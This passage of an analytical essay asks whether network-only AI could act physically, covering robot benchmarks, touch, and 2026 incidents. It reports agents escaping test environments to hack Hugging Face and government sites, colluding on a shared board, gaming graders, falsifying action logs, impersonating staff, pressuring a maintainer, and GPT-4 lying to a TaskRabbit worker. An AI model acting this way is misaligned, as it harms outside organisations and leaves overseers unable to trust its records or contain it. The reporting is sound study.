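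In *Embodied First Exam* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how much easier simulation makes robot tasks. They gave eight AI agents 456 difficult tasks on many types of simulated robot. In the standard version, agents had only the robot's sensors and usually couldn't start again after a mistake. Astra, the best of the eight, solved 33.6% of these tasks. In an easier version of 391 of the tasks, agents could read the exact position of everything and restart as often as they liked. Astra solved 77% of these, compared with 30% of the same tasks in the standard version.

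Being able to restart helped Astra more than knowing exactly where everything was. A robot in a real kitchen can't put a broken egg back together and try again, so practice in simulation has an advantage over practice in the real world. Pausing the simulation while Astra was thinking also helped. Of 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, it solved 23 with the pause and 17 without.

### Brooks on hands and touch

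Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well, however much video companies show them. Machine learning has succeeded with speech, pictures and text, he wrote, because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts of the signal mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out what a listener needs to hear to understand a voice. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch.

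Touch also provides detailed information. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a film of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had called the remaining problem "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

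The match experiment supports Brooks, but his critics can also cite it, because the woman did eventually light the match. She compensated for the numbness by looking carefully and trying again. The usual reply to Brooks is that robots could also compensate, using other sensors or better software. However, the woman had used sensitive fingers all her life and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

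One of Leet and colleagues' tasks, stacking bowls, supports this reply. The robot had to pinch each bowl by its thin wall, and the gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held the wall or nothing. The five better models learned to lift the gripper and look, and they completed the task in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker models completed it in at most 25%. All nine used the same robot and cameras, so better software had made up for a missing sense of touch. Jia and colleagues' towel folding is weaker evidence against Brooks, because he accepts that robots can fold towels by sight.

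Robot hands with fingers are harder to control than grippers. The robot company Galbot tested Astra on ten tasks with simulated five-fingered hands (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). It compared Astra with a version of π<sub>0.5</sub> that had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, and with a combination of the two in which Astra could correct π<sub>0.5</sub>'s movements.

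| Score out of 100 | π<sub>0.5</sub> alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bottles and cans | 72 | 14 | 100 |
| Standing an egg upright | 6 | 12 | 38 |
| Inserting bread into a slot | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Putting nesting dolls in order | 16 | 2 | 24 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

Astra often pushed an object away as it closed the fingers, or lifted it with too weak a grip. It was also worse than specially trained policies at turning an object within the hand. Even together, Astra and π<sub>0.5</sub> did poorly on the tasks that needed the finest control. Brooks would expect a robot without good touch data to fail at tasks like these. But the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with better touch sensors, so it can't show that poor touch data caused the failures.

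So far, Brooks is right about delicate finger work, but his argument doesn't extend to everything people do with their hands. A gripper with a camera can already do many useful jobs, though slowly. His forecast about profitable humanoids also depends on cost and reliability, which laboratory tests don't measure.

### Borrowing a skill instead of learning it

The Galbot team's results also suggest that an AI may not need to learn movement skills itself. When Astra and π<sub>0.5</sub> worked together, Astra generated or corrected only about 12% of the movements, stepping in when, for example, an object had slipped or the hand was reaching for the wrong place. π<sub>0.5</sub> supplied the rest. The pair did better than either alone because it combined Astra's understanding of the task with π<sub>0.5</sub>'s finger control.

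Borrowing movement skills from a trained robot policy doesn't always help an AI model. In Berman and colleagues' tests, every model that supervised a policy on familiar tasks did worse than the policy alone, mostly because the model overruled good movements. On new tasks that the policy couldn't do at all, the strongest models had some success. In the Galbot team's tests on ten simpler tasks with a single arm, adding the policy π<sub>0.5</sub> lowered Astra's success rate from 98% to 92%. The policy alone succeeded in only 36% of trials because it had no training data for those tasks.

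A language model practically has to rely on another program to make a legged robot walk, because the robot falls over unless its joints are adjusted dozens of times per second. In one of the Galbot team's tests, Astra made 250 decisions for a 30-second run by a simulated humanoid. Each decision took about 40 seconds, so the simulation was paused for nearly three hours in total. Astra supplied only the planned movements while another program controlled the joints, yet none of its five attempts reached the goal. Most commercial robot dogs can already walk, however, and Berman and colleagues found that models could steer one through simple spaces by setting its direction and speed.

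Some agents can also train a policy themselves. Wang and colleagues gave agents a graphics processor and training software for a simulated soccer task, and only the policies the agents trained themselves won. An AI with enough computing power could therefore develop some movement skills without anyone demonstrating them, at least where a good simulator exists.

The amount of real-world data from a body that current systems need varies greatly with the skill. A general-purpose model may need none to steer a machine that already moves by itself. V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of such data to pick things up and put them down. For work with fingers, a policy trained on as many as 100 demonstrations per task still failed most of the time at the most delicate jobs, and nobody knows how much data would be enough or whether it would have to include touch.

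Even if a movement skill has to come from a body, it may not have to be the AI's own body. An AI can use a skill it hasn't learned by sending instructions to a robot with a trained policy. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) points out that this requires no new robot hardware, only software that lets the AI read the robot's sensors and send it commands. Somebody would normally have to permit the connection, but Isola warns that attackers could exploit it. He expects slow responses and unreliable control to remain a problem for now, especially where a mistake could hurt someone.

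## What AI agents have done through computer networks alone

An AI that acts only through computer networks can try to reach any computer connected to the internet. Before 2026, people who argued about how much harm such an AI could do relied mostly on imagined scenarios and on what human hackers had done. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations without being told to, and the companies and outside investigators described some of these incidents in detail.

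### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company didn't know which model powered the agents. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

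OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on a server they all used to install software, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

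The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had thought and done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The records were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

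Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, rather than for the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out, the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

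The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one of them, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking exercises. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, but it had to rebuild machines and replace passwords. The agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

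The agents could probably have done far more damage with that much access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The harm was therefore limited more by the agents' goals than by their abilities, and another group of agents with the same access and a destructive goal might have deleted everything it could reach.

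Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a freely available model that they could run on their own computers. When they cut the agents off on 13 July, the attack was already weakening. Many of the agents, including all the central coordinators METR identified, had stopped running around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

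OpenAI took much longer to notice. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run programs on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords its agents had used, it learned that they were already invalid.

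OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results suggest that people can prevent such incidents, but OpenAI tested its own safeguards and had improved the monitoring after studying this attack. The safeguards may work less well against behaviour nobody has seen yet.

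### How well the agents cooperated

Karnofsky's argument from numbers works only if AIs cooperate, and the Hugging Face agents cooperated readily. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise but give the rest useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

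The agents also trusted one another too easily. One agent planned to run a program on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that this was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

This is much better evidence for cooperation than a thought experiment, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the agents had similar training and all wanted to fool the same grader. They still interfered with one another and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. A plan to take over the world would have to continue despite such refusals for much longer than a weekend.

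Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 records in which an agent appeared to issue one command while the computer ran another. All of these were small trials, and the falsification was aimed at the automatic grader rather than at people. But investigators rely on the same records to find out what happened, and according to the report, more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

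### Real targets in practice exercises

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, some as early as April. One model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems ran it, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

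The people who set up these tests had made serious mistakes, telling the model that it had no internet access when it did and giving an imaginary target the same name as a real website. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic explained that Claude had therefore treated the real systems as part of the exercise. An OpenAI model also attacked a real website after a similar mix-up by Irregular, a company that runs such tests. Irregular's spokesperson said that none of the incidents at the company involved a "sophisticated cyber action". The Record noted that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of one agent going to "extensive lengths".

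Anthropic first presented the three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes how the company had changed its view by the end of August. It still blamed the test setup, but it also blamed the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If inaccurate instructions had simply misled the models, testers could prevent a repetition by giving accurate ones. A model that convinces itself that a real target is imaginary is harder to deal with, because it may do the same when the instructions are accurate.

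In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

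Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer in charge to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They have found no resulting harm, but AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on human vigilance.

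Badly written instructions explain only part of this behaviour. In some runs they made the exercise seem impossible to solve without going outside it, but in others the agent did so even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

### Ordinary tasks and later incidents

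All the incidents described so far began with somebody asking an AI to hack something, if only a practice target. In September, the *New York Times* reported at least four more in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises the report and says one agent had been given only a simple data-retrieval task. An agent that breaks in while looking something up is more worrying than one that goes too far in a hacking exercise, because people ask agents to look things up every day.

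One of the sites was a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the break-in "obviously unacceptable". The agent reportedly saw sensitive government data. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and Australia has begun a forensic investigation. YAC News is a small outlet, so the claim about the files needs confirmation.

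In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist and told them never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which publishes the test that the problems supposedly came from. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents that pretended to be Epoch AI employees.

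Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site, and they also got past further blocks. Epoch AI later agreed to more experiments, and the agents reached its real systems again. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

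Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on, although Epoch AI hasn't verified which model it was. If that is true, the agents' behavior can't be explained in the usual way, by the safeguards being off. But the instructions pushed the agents unusually hard and ordered them never to stop, which few customers would do.

Another incident that month led to a much larger loss of data. A security researcher was testing agents with ARTEX, a freely available program that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. One agent left its test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, an American software company, according to the company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). It copied customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, along with parts of sales and support conversations. The first confirmed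 access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusual activity on 30 October, after the agent had finished, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident and deleted the data. WorkOS admitted that its security had been poor. A cautious company might have kept the agent out, but many companies are careless, and an agent that can try thousands of targets only needs to find a few of them.

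### Criminals with AI agents

Criminals and spies have also adopted ARTEX. A group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at important moments. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders carried out further activity inside nine of them. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) also describes an agent that went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

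These attackers have no reason to keep safeguards on. Researchers at Check Point, which sells security products, could see into ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left them exposed. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that when one operator's requests triggered an Anthropic model's safeguards, the operator switched to more permissive models. Tests with safeguards off therefore give a fairly realistic picture of what a determined criminal can do with AI, though not of how ordinary customers use it.

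Check Point also found cases in which the agents achieved little. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, an operator gave the agents 292 objectives and then left them alone. They exchanged 400,791 messages and found 230 weaknesses or other items worth reporting, but they earned nothing. They sometimes mistook a normal reply from a website for proof that they had stolen the money. This matters for scenarios in which an AI funds its own expansion, because an AI would struggle to do that if it couldn't tell whether it had received any money.

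Research on agents that do legitimate work shows the same pattern. Zhu and Cai reviewed publications up to August 2026 and concluded that there is stronger evidence that agents can act on more and more systems than that they reliably finish tasks, recover from mistakes or stay within their authority. An attacker can tolerate more failures than a bank or hospital can, but still has to know when an attack has succeeded.

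### Measuring the skill directly

Incidents depend on luck and on the victim's defences, so they give only a rough idea of how skilled the agents are. AISI measures their skill with simulated networks, in which every attempt starts from the same position. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10.

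Twenty attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the two were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. But both versions could complete the whole attack by themselves, at least under test conditions.

A low success rate matters less for an intruder than for most workers, because an intruder needs to succeed only once. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This assumes that nobody reacts to the failures, but in a real organisation the first failed attempt may lead staff to fix the weakness it targeted.

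### Cyberattacks that damaged or stopped machines

In the AI incidents described here, the agents gained access to data, passwords and computers, but none of them damaged machinery or cut off anyone's electricity. Human attackers have already used computer networks to cause that kind of harm several times. This counts against the argument, which a defender of the acting claim could make, that these incidents show the limit of what a network-only AI can do.

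| Attack | Physical effect | Duration | Preparation by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Broke roughly 1,000 machines for enriching uranium | Damage continued for months | Years of work by a well-funded team that knew the plant in detail |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | At least six months inside the power companies' networks |
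| Poland, December 2025 | Disabled control equipment at wind and solar farms | No interruption of electricity or heat | Long-term access to the network of a large heating plant |

The computer worm Stuxnet went furthest, because it made machines destroy themselves, but it was also the hardest to produce. The plant's control network wasn't connected to the internet, so somebody probably had to carry the worm inside on a portable drive. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, and its makers reportedly tested it on real machines of the same type as the plant's. An AI without hands would have needed people for both steps, as we would expect from Kelly's objection to "thinkism".

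The attackers in Ukraine had an easier job, since they only had to switch things off. The harm was serious but brief because engineers could go to the substations in person and operate the switches by hand, which restored the power within hours.

In Poland, the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. Operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attempt to interrupt the heating failed despite months of preparation. CERT Polska, the national team that handles such incidents, found that the intruders had previously stolen information about how the heating plant worked. An AI could steal documents too, so it wouldn't always need someone inside a plant to learn how to damage it.

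An attacker may not have to reach the machinery to stop it. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the east coast of the United States. They never took control of the pipeline, but the company shut it down as a precaution for about five days, and many petrol stations ran out of fuel. AI agents have already broken into business networks, so causing physical effects this way would take less new skill than destroying a particular machine.

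A five-day shortage is far from a threat to humanity. In each of these cases, people repaired the damage and the attackers couldn't stop them. To cause a lasting disaster this way, an AI would have to hit many essential services at once, or hit them again faster than engineers could restore them. Neither the human attacks nor the incidents of 2026 come close to that. However, the speed and number of the agents in July make repeated attacks easier to imagine than when each one took a team of people months to prepare.

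More machines are also becoming accessible to AI agents without hacking. Zhu and Cai describe a standard, previewed by Anthropic in August 2026, that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device through a common layer of software. An agent connected this way could cause physical effects using only the access its owner had given it.

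## Whether people would do an AI's physical work

An AI with network access may still need a person to do tasks that no connected machine can do, such as collecting a parcel or replacing a broken pump. The acting claim assumes that an AI couldn't get enough people to work for it. Since 2023, companies, researchers and hobbyists have produced some evidence of how people respond when an AI asks them to do something.

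### Hiring strangers through a website

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Its home page has the slogan "Give your AI a body."

1. The customer describes the task, the place and the proof required, such as a photograph.
2. People apply, and the customer picks one or lets an AI agent choose.
3. The worker does the task and sends the proof.
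4. The customer approves the proof, and the site releases the payment it has been holding.

Agents can connect to the site through software, so nobody has to fill in a form. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some early tasks. One AI offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another task was to pick up a registered package from a post office.

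The site has always had far more workers than agents. In early February it claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or about 1,000 workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Within two weeks of the launch it claimed 539,000 workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform claimed more than 776,000 in July, and the home page claims over 787,000 profiles. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these numbers, but if they are right, most of the workers signed up in the first two weeks.

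Not everyone with a profile is looking for work. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer, signed up mostly out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who tried harder. He offered his time at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, so he began applying for tasks. One agent, offering a job delivering flowers to Anthropic's office, sent him ten messages in a day when he hesitated. For another job, he took a taxi to collect some flyers, but they weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

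### What the listings asked for

Two studies have measured what customers request on RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that the site showed publicly on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them (32.7%) through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. People can use those connections too, so this doesn't prove that an AI chose the task. But one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand. The share of automated listings could also be higher, because a program can operate the web page.

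Workers couldn't reliably tell who was hiring them. The site's data labelled the customer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software.

Mehta and Deshkumar found customers trying to hire people for six kinds of abuse: opening accounts for fraud, impersonating someone, gathering information about places or people, manipulating social media, getting around login checks, and exploiting referral bonuses. The six classes add up to 35 listings, but the study's later test of screening rules counts 51 as abusive, so the share of abusive listings is roughly 12% to 17%. Seven simple rules for scanning the text would have caught all 51 with one false alarm. However, the researchers wrote the rules after classifying the listings, and a careful criminal could reword a request.

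Most of the tasks in February weren't physical, and only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place. One account, using the name Claude, offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with location data. Another requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A third wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

Far more people applied than customers hired. A typical listing attracted 29 applications. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, since one listing can offer hundreds of places, and customers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. One researcher applied for a task by following an Instagram page, as the listing required, and sending a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application or paid.

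By the end of May, physical work was more common. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) gathered 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised a task for a worker. Two people independently recorded what each listing required, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 779 listings, 48.5% required physical action, 37.1% required a photograph as proof, and 30.9% required proof of the worker's identity.

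Only 72 of these listings came from customers labelled as agents or bots. Of those, 75% required physical action, compared with 44.7% of listings from customers labelled as human. The difference is consistent with agents hiring people for what they can't do themselves, but YeckehZaare treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The 72 listings came from 20 customer names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork. The labels may also miss many agents, as they did in February.

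YeckehZaare studied what customers requested, not what workers did, and more than half of the 779 listings were already marked "cancelled". Together, the two studies suggest that many workers are willing but few customers follow through. They provide almost no evidence about how well an agent can manage a physical job from start to finish.

### Agents as employers

An AI could hire someone through an ordinary website. In 2023, OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to block software. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test became a famous example of an AI deceiving someone into helping it, but the testers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and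 the job took no physical effort.

In a longer experiment in 2025, Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, filled the fridge and played the wholesaler. According to Anthropic, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts. At one point the model described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

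Later that year, newer Claude models ran the shop much better and largely stopped losing money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that they still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the models from bad deals, and the model running the shop had to check with a person before buying anything. When an employee reported shoplifting, the model tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

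Andon Labs has since given agents that authority. It opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the workers greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Andon Labs also runs a café this way, where an agent recruited a barista by reading résumés and interviewing applicants by phone, according to Fortune (2026).

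Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay. An AI without a company's backing would need another way to sign contracts and convince workers it would pay them, perhaps through a person who acted for it, knowingly or not.

Some people will take a job even when they know that an AI will supervise them, so an AI may not have to hide what it is when it hires for ordinary paid work. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a start-up run by AI agents and told all applicants this. He told Scientific American that the woman who took the job knew immediately that she was talking to AI agents, and that the agents had basic communication problems one wouldn't find in a normal workplace.

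### Two parties and a parade

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite two public gatherings as early examples of AIs physically coordinating people. One was a storytelling event in San Francisco, and the other was a crowd that gathered for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

The storytelling event came from AI Village, a project in which several AI agents pursue a goal together while the public watches. In 2025, four agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that the agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days, and that one agent made up a budget and later a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents spent four days searching for the list. After 20 days, the people running the project asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. They also supplied someone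 to stream the event online.

The agents found a host themselves: Larissa Schiavo, who volunteered after seeing a request one of them had posted on Twitter. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes on how it should continue. The event drew 23 people. Schiavo says in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she knew most of them, though one attendee reported flying in from Texas. She volunteered out of curiosity and partly to set an example of people cooperating with AIs. As AIs become more familiar, fewer people may help out of curiosity.

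In June 2026, AI Village asked newer models to organise another event, this time with a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's paid or volunteered time. She offered them a choice of venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did, according to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). The lower turnout doesn't show that the newer models were worse organisers, since attendance depends on many things. At both events, the agents relied on a person who was there and could fix problems they couldn't see.

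The parade is a weaker example of coordination. On Halloween in 2024, a large crowd gathered in Dublin for a parade that a website had wrongly advertised. People ran the website, and its owner apologised, calling it a mistake. Even if a language model wrote the announcement, it didn't plan the gathering or give anyone a task. But the incident shows that false information can bring a crowd to a chosen place, which an attacker could use to block a street or distract the police.

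### Persuading people to help

An AI might need to persuade people who don't want the money or wouldn't normally agree to the task. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford released "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". The study found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

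Both comparisons are harder tests than whether an AI is more persuasive than an average person. The donations are especially good evidence because people gave up something of their own, which they don't have to do to agree with an argument.

Giving people many factual claims may be one way the models persuade them. In an earlier study of political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, models tended to be more persuasive when they packed their replies with such claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who helps an AI for months has time to check its claims and ask friends about them, whereas a donor decides within minutes.

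Getting someone to donate is also very different from getting them to help with a crime. Giving to charity is legal, socially approved and finished in one step, whereas a person who helps an AI break the law risks prison and can change their mind at any point. For example, the software volunteer whom an agent pressured during AISI's hacking exercise refused to help. The donation experiment can't show how many people would have agreed to something illegal, and researchers couldn't ethically ask them to.

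Some people apply for work that looks illegal. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing on RentAHuman that offered $150 for each verified account at a financial company, a common way to recruit people for money laundering. It attracted 35 applications, and a request for help with one-time login codes, which banks and other services use to keep intruders out, attracted 79. The applicants may not have understood what they were applying for, and there is no evidence that any of them did the work.

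Asking more people raises the chance of finding a helper, but also the chance that somebody reports the request. If an AI approaches 300 people and each independently has a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them will is only about 5% (0.99<sup>300</sup>). An AI that needed tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses today's systems do, could never recruit them secretly for an obviously criminal plan.

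An AI could avoid much of this risk by splitting the plan into tasks that each look harmless. For example, one worker might photograph a building, a second collect a parcel, and a third deliver it, without any of them knowing about the others. Mehta and Deshkumar describe similar schemes, though they didn't observe one. The drawback is that workers who don't know the purpose of a task can't correct mistakes in the instructions, so the AI has to notice every error itself.

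Yudkowsky and Soares also point to people who became attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. When OpenAI withdrew it, many users demanded it back without the model organising them. This is evidence that an AI can win people's loyalty, and loyal helpers are less likely to report the AI. But asking a company to restore a product they liked required no sacrifice from these users, and nobody knows how many would have broken the law for the model.

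### Whether instructions can replace practice

A willing helper may still lack the skill to do the job. Much of a technician's knowledge is tacit, and an AI that learned mainly from text might be unable to pass it on. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks to carry out by hand. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

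Only 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those with the internet alone completed the core sequence of tasks, or about four people compared with five. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. It also supports the sceptics' view that knowing the instructions is different from being able to carry them out by hand.

However, the trial had so few successes that it would usually have failed to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the tasks. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

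The trial can't show how much newer models would help. By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with models released that year. Better models might give clearer instructions or recognise a mistake from a photograph, but they might make little difference if the novices mainly lacked manual skill, which takes time to develop. The participants also had limited time to practise, while a determined helper could keep trying for a year.

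An AI also has to judge from a distance whether a helper has done the job properly. RentAHuman's customers rely on photographs and other proof from the worker, which a dishonest worker could fake and a model could misread. At the 2026 party in San Francisco, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. One identified it as a utility knife, another as cloth or a strap, and another as a blank white rectangle. A mistake like this could be disastrous for an AI supervising repairs.

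An AI with money could hire someone who already has the skill. We can't tell how well that would work from Hong and colleagues' results for novices. An experienced technician needs fewer instructions and notices more mistakes without being told. But experts are better at recognising what a task is for, so an AI that needed help with a weapon would find it harder to hide its purpose from them than from novices. It would have much less to hide if it ordered routine maintenance, such as replacing a pump in a data centre.

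## Whether an AI on the network could be switched off

Even an AI that could hire technicians to replace its pumps would run on machines that people own and can disconnect. An operator can stop a program, a building manager can lock the server room, and a power company can cut the supply. A network-only AI can't physically prevent any of this, so many people think unplugging it would be enough to stop it.

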